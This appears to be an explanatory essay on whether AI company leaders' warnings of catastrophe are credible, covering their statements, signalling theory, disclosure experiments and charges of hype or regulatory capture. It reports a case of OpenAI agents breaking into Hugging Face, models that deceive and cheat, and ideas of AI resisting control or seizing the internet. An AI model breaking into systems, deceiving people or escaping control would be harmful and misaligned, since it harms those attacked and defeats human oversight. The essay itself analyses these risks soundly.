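# Can AI company leaders who warn of AI's dangers be believed, and do they count themselves among those dangers?

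## What have the leaders of AI companies warned of, and what is in dispute?

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies say the technology they are building could do catastrophic harm, and a few have said it could wipe out humanity. The warnings go back to 2014, in talks, blog posts, open letters and essays, and two of these executives repeated them to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. Because all of them are still building the technology, people have long argued about whether to believe them and how much power over it executives in their position should have.

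Five AI company leaders come up repeatedly. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and now runs it as Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

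The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This could happen through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It could also happen through misuse, since a perfectly obedient model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, mostly addresses loss of control.

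### The warnings from 2014 to early 2026

Musk gave the first of these warnings in August 2014, when he speculated in a tweet that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He compared the people building it to the man in the story who has his pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. In a longer transcript, in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, he also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. Musk ran no AI company then, but he had invested in some, including Vicarious, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*.

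In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everybody. The post is still a decent short account of why alignment might be hard. A developer gives a program something to optimise, which Altman calls a fitness function, and programs often achieve it in ways that nobody predicted. Almost any goal, pursued far enough, can make use of resources that people are using, and staying in existence helps with most goals. So a machine could harm people without hating them, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. Altman said nobody could judge the timing, because self-improving software might make progress look slow and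 then suddenly speed up, in ten years or in a hundred.

That December he and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new organisation that promised to spread the benefits of AI as broadly and evenly as possible. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded with a parable in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In it, a nuclear device is liable to blow up a hemisphere if its builder makes a mistake, and well-meaning elites send the instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it. He argued that if the danger lies in losing control of AI, sharing it widely increases the danger. OpenAI later gave up most of its openness, but people still ask why someone with Altman's fears would start such a company.

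In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes the absence of one big company, Meta.

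The sentence is deliberately short, which limits what a signature proves. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at one in two. It contains no account of who might cause the disaster and no request that anyone stop doing anything.

Amodei went further in October 2023, when he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. This figure combines the risks of a model going wrong by itself, of people or states misusing one, and of AI provoking conflict between them, but people often misquote it as his probability of extinction. It is a personal judgement, not derived from a model or a data set. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he warns against reading such numbers as the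 odds on a roll of the dice, arguing that no fixed probability of disaster exists because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The two positions are compatible if the 10 to 25 per cent describes how he expected people to behave.

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised its message as a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people stepped in quickly and sensibly. Up to this point Amodei had asked for rules, testing and research, but had not asked the industry to slow down.

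### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, and he gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could within six to twelve months take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that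 every frontier company should act as if its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would take in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps to its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models still in training. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work on site as a precedent, and Anthropic has committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would raise legal difficulties and need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Meanwhile, Amodei would keep the restrictions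 on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough over each to align and safeguard it, with outsiders confirming that they had. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he believes that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

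His rivals responded within days. Altman said that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that they endorsed a direction more than a plan. Only Altman made a promise. But Musk also said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about either of Amodei's reasons, because recursive self-improvement happens inside a company before any release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a product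 sold to customers.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and some readers took the essay for marketing. In the November sequel, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states would build it first and that careful people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

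### The Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council in New York at a meeting that France had convened. Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He called for narrow agreements that every state could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, followed by common tests for loss of control and misuse. He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026).

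Altman described two ways in which progress could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI that moves too fast for anyone to follow or interrupt, or the technology could concentrate power in a few hands. He also set a stricter standard than anything in the 2023 statement. He told the Council that a risk of catastrophe of 10 per cent, 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent is unacceptable, and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it. Taken literally, this standard would forbid a good deal of training, since hardly anyone who has publicly worried about the risk claims it is below one in a thousand. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), which reports these remarks, also has him saying that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

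Bengio, who spoke as co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, called the danger "real and imminent". But he said governments should not believe the companies when they claim to be trapped in a race, because the companies' own choices created it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were right. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global bodies.

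### The leaders who are not alarmed

Leaders of AI companies disagree about the dangers. Zuckerberg said in a live video in 2017 that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He had shifted somewhat by July 2025, when he granted in a letter on what he calls personal superintelligence that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away. But he treats these as problems for a competent company to manage, and emphasizes giving individuals the technology.

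Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which trains some models but earns its money from the chips that most other models run on. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Huang thinks safety comes from developing AI in the open, as medicine is developed, and that a company working in private has no right to tell everyone else that its work is safe.

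Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now head of his own start-up, has the most developed technical objection to the warnings. He thinks large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a working grasp of the physical world and cannot really plan. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and in 2023 he called the idea of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement, so the most senior scientists disagree with one another, as the companies do.

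### Four questions

Arguments about these executives usually conflate four questions: whether their warnings are true, whether the executives believe them, whether they act on them, and whether they should hold power over the technology.

These questions need different kinds of evidence. Whether AI could escape human control depends on facts about AI systems, not on anyone's motives. Sincerity means only that a leader believes what he says, and it can be judged by what he said before he had anything to sell and what he has given up because of the belief. His conduct can be checked against the record. The question about power depends partly on his character and partly on who can overrule or remove him, so even a thoroughly sincere leader may be a bad choice.

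LeCun's view of language models implies that the forecast in Amodei's September essay, of a swarm seizing the internet, is wrong, whether or not Amodei believes it. Romero mentions readers who saw the essay as a ploy ahead of the share offering, but he takes Amodei's worries at face value because he thinks one can find flaws in the argument without doubting Amodei's sincerity. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which is evidence that his general concern is sincere, but not that he believes this particular forecast.

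Even by Amodei's own account, Anthropic's conduct has been mixed. It took in the evaluators but kept building frontier models, and he concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that its best safety practice is "woefully inadequate" for what it is building. So he doesn't think it is a very good trade to have Anthropic race to the front in order to raise other companies' standards. It is therefore consistent to believe that Amodei is right about the danger, means what he says and partly acts on it, but should not be the one in charge.

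The same distinctions show why some popular inferences are mistaken. A leader who keeps building what he fears is not necessarily lying about the fear, because he may think that rivals would build it anyway and do it worse. But his sincerity does not make him safe to rely on. Altman has said something close to this about himself. He told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2026, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He also said at the Security Council that a company which believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief to justify almost anything.

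## When does a warning from someone who profits from the product deserve belief?

Altman gave up nothing by advising the G7 countries, and he could have given the same advice without meaning it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. People often exchange useful information this way. If someone tells a friend which café he is waiting in, the friend should believe him, since both want to meet. It is harder to know how far to believe a speaker whose goals differ from the listener's. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied that problem with job applicants, politicians and paid advisers, so applying their results to AI executives requires some care.

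### Cheap talk

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then does something that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. Crawford and Sobel showed that when each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. The further apart their interests are, the less he can convey.

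In the simplest version of the model, the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a government wants its response to match the danger. A company leader knows the true figure but wants a response 0.1 stronger than it warrants, perhaps because strict rules would hurt his rivals more than him. If the government took his figures at face value, he would add 0.1 to each of them. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. He can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for those above. The government answers each with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A leader who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either message, and a leader who knows any other figure does best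 by sending the honest one. If he wanted only 0.05 extra, he could credibly send up to three messages. If he wanted 0.25 or more, no message would be credible and the government should ignore him, a case economists call babbling.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a speaker can reveal everything when he and his listener want the same thing, and nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. AI leaders fall between these two extremes. They would die in an extinction like everyone else, but they would get far more of the money and fame if things go well, so they might accept a gamble that the public would refuse.

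In the example, "high" covers 70 per cent of the range and "low" only 30 per cent, so a speaker with a motive to alarm people conveys less information by alarming them than by reassuring them. A speaker with a motive to reassure people conveys less by reassuring them. The listener therefore needs to know which of these motives the speaker has. Crawford and Sobel assume that he does, but people disagree about which motive AI company leaders have. A leader who sells subscriptions might want the public to be calm, while one who is looking for investors, or for rules that burden his competitors, might want it to be worried.

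Repeated dealings can make a speaker more believable. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI systems report their own confidence, cites later work by Sobel in which a speaker who meets the same listener many times tells the truth more often to build credibility. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise lists a reliable history of behaviour among the things that can make words believable. But a track record is most useful when the later claims resemble the earlier ones. People can check an executive's forecasts about next year's models against what happens, but they can't build a similar record for his forecasts of extinction. A speaker who planned to deceive people about something important would also be wise to be honest about small things first.

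### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how people whose word is not enough can still be believed. In his model, employers can't tell able applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from less able ones, who are worth 1. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1, in effort as well as money, but costs the able worker only a half. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gains by studying, because he ends up with 1.25 instead of 1, while the less able worker would end up with only 0.5. Employers can therefore tell the two apart by their diplomas, even if the education taught the workers nothing.

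The diploma works as a signal because it is harder for one kind of person to earn than for the other, and being hard to earn would not be enough by itself. A costly signal, in this sense, is an act that someone insincere would find too burdensome to imitate. A large safety budget is therefore poor evidence of a company's motives if a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would spend the same amount.

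The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in a 2023 paper, *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals a little more loosely, as statements or actions that will lose the sender political support, reputation or money if he backs down. A promise can therefore count if breaking it would hurt the sender. Like the political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, *Decoding Intentions* starts from the premise that people can't make their private intentions credible just by stating them when listeners know they have reason to misstate them.

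CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as to test its models, and risks losing face if it breaks it. Sunk costs are paid at the outset, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Installment costs come due later, and CSET's examples include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for how data centres use their chips. A company pays reducible costs up front but can later offset them, as with the expense of making a model easier to interpret. By Spence's reasoning, a reducible cost separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if the sincere ones can recover more of it.

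One case study in the CSET report covers language model releases. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a long document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked it, but CSET judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its model, Claude, until another company released something similar, and CSET treated the delay as an installment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes her judgement better informed but also harder for an outsider to weigh.

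The delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to estimate what these acts cost a company. They would have to know how good Claude was, whether it was ready for customers, and how many customers Anthropic would have won. CSET concedes that companies may calculate costs differently from governments, and that signals can be noisy and contradict one another.

### Arguing against one's own interest

People tend to trust a speaker who says something that hurts his own interests. American courts make an exception to the ban on hearsay for statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make them only if he believed them.

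In 1966, Elaine Walster and colleagues tested how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion. They had people read an argument about how much power prosecutors and courts should have, and varied both the side it took and the speaker, who was either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker law enforcement, but when he argued for stronger law enforcement he was very persuasive, about as much as the prosecutor. The textbook chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly attributes this result to people trusting a speaker more when he seems to have nothing to gain.

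Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at why this happens in an experiment published in 1978. Students read a political candidate's speech about an environmental dispute after learning something about his background or his audience. This led some students to expect the position he took and others to expect the opposite. Candidates who defied expectations, for example by defending the environment to a business audience, changed more minds than candidates who argued as expected, and the students thought them less biased.

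Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two biases that a listener may suspect in a speaker. Reporting bias means the speaker is hiding his real view to please somebody, while knowledge bias means his background has given him a lopsided picture of the facts. An AI leader who gives a speech that his investors hate partly answers the suspicion of reporting bias. But he may still be sincerely wrong because he has spent ten years among people who are terrified of AI.

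Both experiments measured what persuades people, not whether they should be persuaded. A speaker who understands the effect can exploit it by pretending that a convenient statement is painful to make. Nobody doubted where a criminal's interest lay, but an AI leader's interest is much less obvious. If the head of a cigarette company says that smoking kills, he gives smokers no new reason to want a cigarette. But if an AI leader says that models like his could soon seize control of the internet, he also implies that they are extraordinarily good with computers, and investors, engineers and generals may want them for that reason, even if the warning hurts him with other audiences.

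Whether a leader's warning about his own product goes against his interest depends on what the warning implies. "Our models may soon be able to design a pathogen" implies that the models are very capable, which could attract investors. "We don't know how to make our models obey us" implies less capability and should worry a customer who is about to let one manage his accounts. "Our safeguards failed last month" offers investors almost nothing to like. It also matters whether the speaker is talking about the whole industry or his own company, because a warning about all AI gives customers no reason to switch to a rival. Timing can also help in judging a warning. Altman could not have been promoting a product in his 2015 blog post, because the product didn't exist yet.

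Some warnings may be bad for business. Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's direct way of talking about danger may be turning users against it. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and later cut to rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had taken it for satire. If Fortune has read the public mood correctly, the warnings hurt Anthropic more than they seem to. But harm that a company did not foresee is weak evidence about its motives, because a company that only wanted to seem responsible could have misjudged its audience and run the same advertisement.

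### Admitting a conflict of interest

A leader can also tell his listeners that he has money at stake. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that such disclosure can leave listeners worse off, contrary to the usual assumption that they will discount what he says by about the right amount.

The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to play a game with six jars of coins. Daylian Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the game in detail. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more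 when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this, in large bold type right under the suggestion. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much each one exaggerated.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator told |
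|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more when they knew about the conflict (a difference that could be chance), but the advice was $4 higher. Their errors grew and they earned less, while advisers earned more, although neither difference in pay quite reached statistical significance. Most students undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved estimators closer to the true value by accident, which is why a hidden conflict seems to have done them no harm. When Cain measured estimators'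 errors against what impartial advisers thought the jars were worth, the errors rose from $3.41 with honest incentives to $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers behaved worse after disclosure. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects his listener to discount his advice inflates it to compensate. The second is moral licensing. Most people feel some guilt about misleading others, but less once they have given a warning. An adviser can come to think biased advice is fair because the listener had been warned.

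A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of real houses, was less artificial. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with honest incentives suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed a conflict $255,394. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later found that listeners still discounted biased advice too little, but did better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. This is a reason to read an AI executive's warning beside one from a scientist with no company to promote.

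Numbers may be especially hard to discount. Cain also reports an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the size of the American population after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students also read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference. A listener who has heard an AI leader put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent may therefore be influenced by the number even if he distrusts the leader.

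Other researchers have qualified these findings. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree. They argue that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that it remains risky where the bias is unintentional. AI executives' bias may well be unintentional. But they speak under their own names for years, with much more than a few dollars at stake, and nobody is sure whether they gain more by overstating the dangers or understating them. The experiments give no reason to assume that leaders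 who admit a conflict go on to exaggerate more, but they are a good reason not to believe leaders more because they admitted it.

### How much should a speech or an act change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why acts usually deserve more weight than speeches. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

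Suppose an observer thinks it 50 per cent likely that a certain leader puts safety first, meaning that he would give up profit or position for it when they conflict. The leader then makes a speech about the dangers of AI. The observer thinks that 90 per cent of leaders who put safety first would make such a speech, but so would 60 per cent of those who don't. The new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 per cent.

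Now suppose that he did something expensive instead, which 40 per cent of leaders who put safety first would do and only 5 per cent of the others. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.2 ÷ 0.225 = about 89 per cent.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 1.5 for the speech and 8 for the act. The act is therefore the stronger evidence, even though most leaders who put safety first would never take such an expensive step. Declining to take it is weaker evidence in the other direction. If a leader had the chance and declined, the probability that he puts safety first would fall from 50 per cent to about 39. Repeating the speech adds little, because a leader who gave the first would probably give the next nine whatever his priorities, so the tenth should hardly change anyone's mind.

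### Four tests of an act

The result for the expensive act depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, the share of leaders with other priorities who would have done the same. To estimate that share, it helps to ask what the leader gave up, whether outsiders could verify the act, whether he could reverse it, and whether events forced it on him.

A leader's sacrifice is the difference between what he has after acting and what he would have had otherwise. He sacrifices nothing by delaying a product that isn't ready. A safety team of fifty people is a serious expense for a start-up but a minor one for Google, so the same act can be informative from one company and not from another.

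*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, describes two opposite kinds of model. In the first, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify what he says. In the second, they can't verify it, and he can lie as much as he likes without direct penalty. Amodei's embedded evaluators would move a company's claims about its own safety practices closer to the first kind, provided that the evaluators choose what to examine and are free to publish what they find. Listeners should then worry less about false statements and more about omissions.

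If a speaker can rewrite his promise, its credibility depends largely on what he would lose by doing so. This applies to safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, because a company can usually amend its own framework. A contract with an outside body is harder to get out of, and a company that has let a rival launch first can't undo the delay. But a leader may have honest reasons to avoid an irrevocable commitment, since the field changes fast and he might bind himself to the wrong thing. Refusing to make one is therefore weaker evidence against him than breaking one would be.

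Even a very expensive act may be weak evidence of a leader's priorities if events pushed him into it. After an accident, a subpoena or a customer revolt, a leader who cares nothing for safety may slow down too. If 35 per cent of such leaders would do so, rather than 5 per cent, the act in the example raises the probability from 50 per cent to only 53. A leader who slows down before anything has gone wrong, while his rivals carry on and no law requires it, gives much better evidence of his priorities than one who does so a week after his own system has caused an accident.

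## Are the warnings marketing, a distraction or a bid for favourable rules?

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 is hard to judge by these tests because so much else was happening. He published it two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, days after one of Anthropic's own researchers resigned in alarm, and about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares on the stock market. Critics suggest that a company leader might talk about catastrophe to advertise his product, to draw attention away from harm it already does, or to get rules that suit his company. A leader with any of these motives could still believe his warning, while choosing the timing, audience and remedy that most benefit him.

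### Danger as an advertisement

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its own power but turns the promises into threats. He had academics and journalists in mind, but people now make the same complaint about AI companies, whose warnings also advertise how capable their models are. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, thinks Altman's warnings that AI will eliminate much human work signal to investors that a boom is coming and that they must not miss it.

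Two observers think the companies are promoting their own caution more than their models' power. In early June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. At about the same time, both floated ideas for slowing the whole industry down. Gary Marcus, an academic and well-known critic of AI hype, said this "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash against AI, according to Daily Sabah. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, also thinks the companies are courting investors by looking like the safest bet, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* in the Los Angeles Times.

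If the warnings are mainly advertising, we would expect leaders to exaggerate what their models will soon be able to do. We would also expect them to warn most when they are raising money, and to say more about their models' power than about their own failures to control them.

### Distraction from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, more surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside current safety problems, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

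The warnings could be a distraction even if the risk of extinction is real. Legislators and journalists have limited time, and an AI company would probably prefer a hearing about what AI might do by the end of the decade to one about its military contracts or data centres, since nobody can sue it over an extinction that hasn't happened. If the warnings are meant to distract, we would expect company leaders to avoid talking about the harm their products do now, and independent experts to worry mostly about that harm.

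Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies are distracting people from the extinction risk itself. He told the Associated Press that "all of this talk" is a way to dissipate the political will that has built up, and that somebody should use that will to do something good.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules or regulators to suit its own interests, for instance by shutting out competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would sideline its rivals, and LeCun has argued much the same. Vice-President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.

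Kinzinger makes the most careful version of this argument, because he accepts that AI could be dangerous and wants national rules. He notes that a rich company can easily afford embedded evaluators and a start-up can't. Suppose the evaluators and the staff to deal with them cost $20 million a year (an invented figure). Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* (Goel, 2026), so it would spend about 0.025 per cent of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

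But the start-up would pay only if the rule covered it, and Amodei's proposal applies to frontier companies. A newcomer training a frontier model would need billions of dollars for chips, so another $20 million would hardly stop it. Limits on the speed of progress could protect the incumbents much better, because they might keep the companies in their current order.

Kinzinger also finds it suspicious that Altman and Musk, who agree with Amodei on almost nothing, endorsed his essay so quickly. He doubts that rivals would do this unless the deal was good for all of them. He may be right, but they would also agree quickly if each was frightened and could slow down without falling behind only if the others did too.

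Some of the accusers have financial interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and LeCun runs an AI company that the blogger Scott Alexander values at $3 billion. Whittaker and Shoker have less obvious reasons to want the warnings dismissed.

If leaders are warning of AI's dangers to win favourable rules, we would expect them to ask for rules they can afford to follow and their rivals can't, prefer to choose their own inspectors, and resist anything that would restrict them more than their competitors.

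### Alexander's reply

Alexander, whose parable about OpenAI appeared in 2015, answered all these charges in October 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He calls them "clearly false" and argues that experts who don't work for the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His first argument relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

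Researchers were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined the answers of 1,489 people to three versions of the question, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Alexander adds that 72 per cent of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

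The low response rate is a serious weakness if worried people were more likely to reply. The 51 per cent amounts to about 760 people, or roughly 4 per cent of everyone AI Impacts invited. It is very likely that some of the others shared their view, but nobody knows how many. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098.

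Critics also objected to earlier rounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 edition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for that edition and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the method because of misunderstandings.

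AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less at those venues. This helps Alexander's case, because it means the worry in the survey comes mostly from people the companies don't pay.

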